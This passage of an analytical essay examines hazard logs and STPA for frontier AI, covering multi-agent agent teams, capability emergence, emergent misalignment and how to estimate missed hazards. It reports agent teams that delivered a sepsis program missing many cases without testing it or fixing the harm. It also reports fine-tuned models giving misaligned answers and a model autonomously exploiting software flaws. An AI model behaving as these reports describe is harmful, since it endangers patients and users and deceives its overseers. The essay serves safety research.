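One job was to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, which the instructions described as fatal if missed. Treatment cost $4,000 per patient and discharge $500. The program had to catch at least 95% of cases while keeping the average cost per patient to $1,000 or less. It could not do both, because 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis and the budget covered treatment for only 14. A program that stayed within the budget would miss at least half the cases, so the agents had to choose between saving patients and meeting the budget.

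Teams generally made worse choices than single agents. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the share of sepsis cases caught was about 59 percentage points lower for teams. The gap was 36 points for Claude Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but only about 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6. The ranking changed on a second job, building a news recommender that had to balance readership against misinformation. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap on that job, 3 points, and the other four models had gaps of 12 to 17. A developer could not have predicted a team's behaviour from tests of the single agent, or from the same team's results on another job.

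Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program, to notice that it would harm patients, or to try to fix it once they noticed. Across all the models, single agents caught about 24 percentage points more cases than teams. After the researchers adjusted for those three behaviours, the difference fell to about 4 points and was no longer statistically significant. The explanation fitted the news recommender less well.

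Having agents review one another's work did not reliably help, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems. The most reliable remedy combined a safety document from the manager with a designated safety lead, a coder who was responsible for the whole system and allowed to change any part of it. This fits Leveson's view that every controller should have clear responsibility and the authority to act on it. She lists diffusion of responsibility among the causes of the explosion at BP's Texas City refinery.

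The study has several limits. The researchers chose two programming jobs on which earlier work had found a gap, and they deliberately made the goals conflict. A Claude model classified the agents' behaviour with access to the outcome of each run, which could have influenced its judgments. In a further test on consulting proposals, the gap was clear for Opus 4.1 but smaller for most other models. The researchers also didn't carry out an STPA, so the results support Leveson's diagnosis more than her method. For hazard logs, the study implies that a rating based on tests of one agent shouldn't be carried over to a team of agents.

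### STPA also starts from a list

STPA begins by naming losses and hazards, so it still has the problem of listing them. Leveson (2013) writes in *STPA Primer* that the method has the same goals as any other hazard analysis technique. According to a guest column in Water Online (2022), the loss at the top of an STPA comes in practice from a process hazard analysis, an older method used in industrial plants. Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, took 18 hazards as given and followed one of them through the remaining steps.

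STPA makes the first list easier to write because the list consists of broad losses, such as death or damage to property, and most organizations can agree on a handful. The detailed search comes later and follows the control diagram. Analysts answer four questions about each control action, so if the diagram shows 30 control actions, they have 120 questions to answer and can tell when they have finished.

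The list is then only as good as the diagram, because an analyst who leaves out a controller will never ask about its actions. Heikkilä and colleagues found it very challenging to check whether a control structure had everything it needed. According to the handbook, STPA can reveal "unknown unknowns" early in development. It may well reveal some, but analysts can work through every question without learning what the diagram omitted, so they would need a separate way to estimate how many hazards they had missed.

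For a general-purpose model, Khlaaf's difficulty recurs at the third step of STPA. An action is unsafe only in some context, and for a public chatbot the contexts include whatever its users are doing. Heikkilä and colleagues report that the handbook suggests drawing the system's boundary around the parts its designers control, which would leave out most of those users. STPA therefore seems best suited to decisions a developer or deployer makes itself, such as when to release a model, who gets access to it and when to shut it down. It can show how these decisions might go wrong even if everyone follows the procedure, but it can't list what people will ask the model to do.

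## Can a hazard list keep up with new capabilities?

The third objection is that a hazard list made early in design can be out of date before release, because developers discover many of a model's abilities only by testing it after training. Khlaaf's and Leveson's objections would apply even to a model that never changed.

A hazard list can also go out of date without the model being retrained, as users find better prompts and connect the model to new tools. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) points out that evaluators may test a model with less computing time, fewer attempts or weaker tools than its later users will have.

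### The Codex row, rated again

Khlaaf and colleagues rated the hazard of Codex helping someone build a weapons system 1E (catastrophic but improbable) because the model could handle only narrow tasks. An analyst rating the same hazard for a 2026 model could keep the description, trigger and effects word for word, but the reason for rating it improbable no longer holds. According to *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, the Claude Mythos model that Anthropic announced in April 2026 autonomously found and exploited previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. It also chained several flaws together into single attacks.

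If the analyst decides that the event is now probable, the code becomes 1B, and the decision in OpenAI's table changes from "acceptable with management review" to stopping operations and fixing the problem immediately. A smaller increase in likelihood would also change the decision, since upper management has to decide at 1D and operations must already stop at 1C. Even if the original controls still lowered severity to major, they wouldn't restore the old decision, because the result would be 3B, which upper management must accept or reject. One of those controls, a limit on generating helper functions, would also make a modern coding assistant close to useless.

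The evidence on Mythos doesn't establish the B, though, because breaking into a browser is a different task from writing missile guidance software. The probability also depends on how many hostile groups try, what they need besides code, and how well the developer screens requests. OpenAI could mostly ignore these questions in 2022 because its model was of so little use to anyone that the answers didn't matter. A capability evaluation was therefore enough to support an E, but a B also needs evidence on these questions.

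### Whether abilities arrive suddenly

If abilities improved smoothly, analysts could forecast when an E would become a D and schedule their reviews to match. Researchers have argued for several years about whether they do. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), Wei and colleagues reported in 2022 that on some tasks models do no better than chance until they reach a certain size, and then improve sharply. Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that such jumps might come from how researchers score the tests.

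Steady improvement in a model can look like a sudden jump in its test score. Suppose a test counts a ten-digit answer as correct only if every digit is right, and a model's errors on different digits are independent. A model that gets each digit right half the time will score about 0.1%. At 90% accuracy per digit it will score about 35%, and at 99% it will score about 90%.

This is partly reassuring, since a developer who measures accuracy digit by digit can anticipate the jump. But harm often depends on getting the whole task right. An exploit with nine correct steps out of ten usually doesn't work, so the hazard can still arrive suddenly even if the underlying skill improves gradually.

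Better scoring also removes only some of the irregularity. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found smooth, predictable improvement on only 18 (39%). On the others, performance jumped, fell, fluctuated or showed no trend. More hopefully, *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) reports that a model's pretraining loss, which measures how badly it predicts text, corresponds closely to its capabilities as long as developers keep the training data the same. This presumably helps less when developers change their data from one model to the next.

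Some of the suddenness with which capabilities appear seems to be due to chance. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small models on addition using hundreds of random seeds, which set a model's starting values and the order of its training examples. At many sizes, the models split into those that could add longer numbers than they had seen in training and those that couldn't. The chance of a model succeeding rose gradually with size, but a researcher who trained one model at each size would have seen a sudden jump. The split remained when Zhao and colleagues used a continuous measure of error, so the choice of measure alone doesn't explain it.

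Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, found something similar during training. They studied ten training runs at each of five model sizes. The ability to continue a repeated sequence appeared abruptly and at different points in different runs. Some of the smaller models never acquired it, but every model at the two largest sizes did.

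These models are tiny by commercial standards and the skills are simple, so it is uncertain how far the results carry over. If they do, two models with the same design and data could need different ratings for a skill at the edge of their ability. The analyst would have to test the model that people will use, because results from an earlier training run might not apply.

### Missing hazards and early ones

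A log can fail because it lacks a hazard altogether, or because it contains the hazard with a rating that has expired.

Emergent misalignment may well be missing from hazard lists. Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a model (trained it further) on a narrow set of insecure code examples, and it became misaligned in areas unrelated to code. Researchers have since reproduced the effect with other training data, kinds of model and training methods, according to *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026). *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) reports results for three models, fine-tuned on medical, finance and sports data. The models answered each of 168 prompts from outside the training topic eight times. The medical model gave misaligned answers 26.8% of the time, the finance model 34.5% and the sports model 27.3%.

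An analyst could easily have predicted that training on insecure code would produce more insecure code, but would have had much less reason to list harmful answers to unrelated questions. The general category was already known, since alignment was one of the six hazard sources in the Codex analysis, but the route from narrow training data to broad misbehaviour was new. Engineers need to know that route to block it.

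*Position* (2026), a paper calling for stronger evidence in misalignment research, reports that 54 of 918 coherent responses (5.9%) were misaligned after fine-tuning on harmless data about aesthetic preferences. Data on scatological preferences gave 47 of 1,039 (4.5%), compared with about 4% in an earlier study that used deliberately misaligned code. Perhaps some of what researchers count as emergent misalignment is a side effect of almost any fine-tuning. That would make the finding less striking, but it would also mean that developers can't control the hazard just by screening training data for malicious content.

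Mythos Preview's skill at attacking software is a hazard that people had already listed, but it appeared sooner than expected. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* notes that AISI, a UK government body, had tracked such abilities since 2023. OpenAI's safety framework of December 2023 already included exploits of unknown flaws in its highest risk level.

The timing was harder to foresee. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks into an index. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the index's trend since early 2025 (90% confidence interval 3 to 13 months). The benchmarks mostly measure how well a model can exploit known flaws, and Mythos Preview's practical advantage in finding new ones is less clear. Reports of serious flaws at 21 organizations rose to 262% above their 2025 baseline in May,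 but Anthropic's programme for securing software offered up to $100 million in free use of its models, so some of the increase may reflect more searching. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in curl, a software library that people had already checked heavily.

A company that scheduled its reviews by the earlier trend could have kept an outdated rating for months. Testing each new model before anyone used it would have solved that problem, and a wider search for kinds of hazard would have added little. Finding emergent misalignment would have required that wider search. Retesting the abilities already in a log would not have revealed the misalignment, because nobody would have had a reason to ask a coding model about unrelated subjects.

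### How many hazards are missing

Completeness can mean that analysts have covered every category in a chosen scheme, such as STPA's four questions, or that the list includes every hazard that exists. A reviewer can check the first directly but can only estimate the second. One estimation method comes from ecology, where researchers use it to count animals.

Suppose two teams analyse the same system separately. One finds 40 hazards, the other finds 30, and 12 appear on both lists. The second team found 12 of the first team's 40, or 30%. If it was equally good at finding all the hazards, its own 30 must also be about 30% of the total:

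40 × 30 / 12 = 100

Together the teams found 40 + 30 − 12 = 58 different hazards, so they missed about 42. Software engineers call this method capture-recapture and use it to decide whether to keep inspecting a document. *Predicting Defect Content and Quality Assurance Effectiveness* (2014) explains that if most defects appear on only one inspector's list, many probably remain, and that suitable estimates need at least four inspectors. With two teams, a small change in the overlap greatly changes the estimate.

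| Hazards on both lists | Estimated total | Found | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 120 | 60 | 60 |
| 12 | 100 | 58 | 42 |
| 15 | 80 | 55 | 25 |
| 24 | 50 | 46 | 4 |

The overlap also depends on whether someone judges "wrong drug dose" on one list to be the same hazard as "false medical information" on the other.

The formula requires every hazard to have the same chance of detection and treats the inspectors' results as independent (*Estimating the rate of defects under imperfect sampling inspection*, 2017). Real teams tend to miss the same hazards. In *Process Hazard Scenario Completeness as a Key Result Indicator* (2026), Mukharror, Hakim and colleagues gave eight HAZOP teams the same drawing of a pressure vessel that separates oil, gas and water. Three experts had agreed on 54 valid accident scenarios. The teams found between 24% and 35% of them, averaging 29%, even though the vessel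 was a single piece of equipment with a known purpose.

The experts' scenarios fell under 18 kinds of deviation, and the average team covered about a fifth of these. If the teams' omissions had been independent and every kind equally easy to spot, the eight teams together would have missed about three kinds. They actually missed eight, including corrosion, erosion and everything to do with temperature, but every team found the blocked outlet. When teams notice the same obvious hazards and overlook the same obscure ones, their lists overlap more and the formula underestimates what they missed.

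New capabilities also break the assumption that the set of hazards stays fixed while the teams count it. If the next version of the model brings 20 new hazards, the total in the first example rises to 120 and the number missing to 62, but the estimate in the log will still be 42. A developer would have to repeat the exercise for each version. Even then, the estimate leaves out any hazard that neither team could have imagined. It also doesn't indicate how severe the missing hazards are, so they might all be trivial or include one worse than everything on the list.

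### The case for an imperfect list

Defenders of hazard lists accept most of this criticism. In *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards*, Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues (2024) compiled a large catalogue for general-purpose AI and warned readers not to treat it as exhaustive. They argue that safety engineers are fallible and much less likely to overlook something if they go through a checklist, and that a list is a starting point for finding more.

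The pressure vessel study supports hazard lists better than its low percentages suggest. Corrosion, erosion and abnormal temperatures all appear in the study's benchmark, a published industry table. A team that worked through the table line by line would have had to consider each of them. Without a list, analysts depend on whatever they happen to think of, and in this study eight teams missed the same hazards.

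Analysts can also revise a list. Ziosi and colleagues say that a risk register should record the scope and assumptions of the analysis, the methods used to identify risks, and each change as a new version. For AI, an entry could also name the test result that would reopen it. The Codex row, for example, might be reopened if a model wrote working software across several modules from a high-level description, which Codex struggled to do. This is a specific form of the assumption monitoring that Leveson recommends. It should catch most hazards that arrive early, if developers test often enough and the tests bring out what the model can do.

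*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) proposes searching for unlisted hazards by starting from aspects of the AI system itself, including its capabilities, its knowledge of particular fields, and its affordances, meaning what its surroundings allow it to do. Suppose a new model can write exploits, has knowledge of water treatment plants, and has access to the internet. An analyst would look for hazards related to each of these aspects and trace how those hazards could harm people. The analyst would also work backwards from possible harms to their causes. Wisakanto and colleagues then ask analysts to estimate likelihood and severity in broad bands, such as orders of magnitude, and to write down the evidence and assumptions.

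This partly answers Khlaaf, because the analyst can begin without a list of uses. It also gives the analyst a way to respond to a new capability before any accident has happened, though somebody still has to notice the capability. Wisakanto and colleagues describe their search as sampling the space of hazards, and accept that no current method can guarantee safety. For risks nobody can foresee, they advise leaving ample room for error in the assessment.

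The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (July 2025) pairs a set of named risks with a duty to look for others. This is sensible because a developer can't ignore a well-known hazard or stop once it has covered the named ones. The duty to look for other risks is harder to enforce. If a company reports no new hazards, a regulator can't easily tell whether the model has none or the company didn't look hard. Comparing lists from two teams that searched separately would at least provide some evidence of effort.

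### Hazards that nobody has listed

Ziosi and colleagues are less confident that revision is enough. They find that company safety frameworks focus on what models can do and tend to do, and pay less attention to affordances and to where people use the models. Most organizations don't systematically list possible misuses. Incident databases help analysts add entries, but many rely on voluntary reports, which are skewed towards events that attract publicity. Past incidents are also a poor guide to new kinds of accident. Ziosi and colleagues treat identifying events that have never happened before as an open problem.

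These are not complaints from opponents of hazard lists. Wisakanto and Gipiškis are both among the paper's co-authors.

*Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, by Collman, Rogero and Brewer, is more critical. Its main complaint is that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI identify individual risks without estimating the total, which includes risks nobody has thought of. The risks people can describe are not representative of the rest. The paper reviews company frameworks dated between December 2023 and March 2025, so some details may be out of date. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies catastrophic risks from AI, published it in a series that represents its authors' own views.

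Collman and colleagues give the example of Anthropic, which acknowledged in its framework that highly persuasive models could be dangerous but left them out of its commitments because it didn't understand the risk well enough. In a hazard log, a poorly understood hazard would normally get an entry and a cautious rating. Collman and colleagues also object to treating test results as an upper limit on ability. A test shows the minimum a model can do, and if the model fails, the testers may just not have found the right prompt. This weakens any log that relies on evaluations to reopen its entries.

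They want companies to publish a figure for total risk, covering both known and unknown hazards, even if the figure is partly a guess. This is a fair request, since anyone who releases a model based on a hazard list already assumes that the unlisted hazards are tolerable. But it is hard to see how a company could justify one figure over another. Capture-recapture estimates how many hazards are missing, not how much harm they could do. The method of Wisakanto and colleagues, which Rogero also co-wrote, offers a way to structure risk estimates but can't supply data on unprecedented events.

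A developer can prepare for unlisted hazards without settling on a figure. Collman and colleagues point to nuclear plants, where redundant safety measures often let operators recover even from several previously unseen failures. For a general-purpose model, comparable measures might include releasing it to a small group first, watching for unexpected behaviour, and keeping the ability to withdraw it quickly. A row-by-row log can easily undervalue such measures, because each row records only their effect on that row's hazard.
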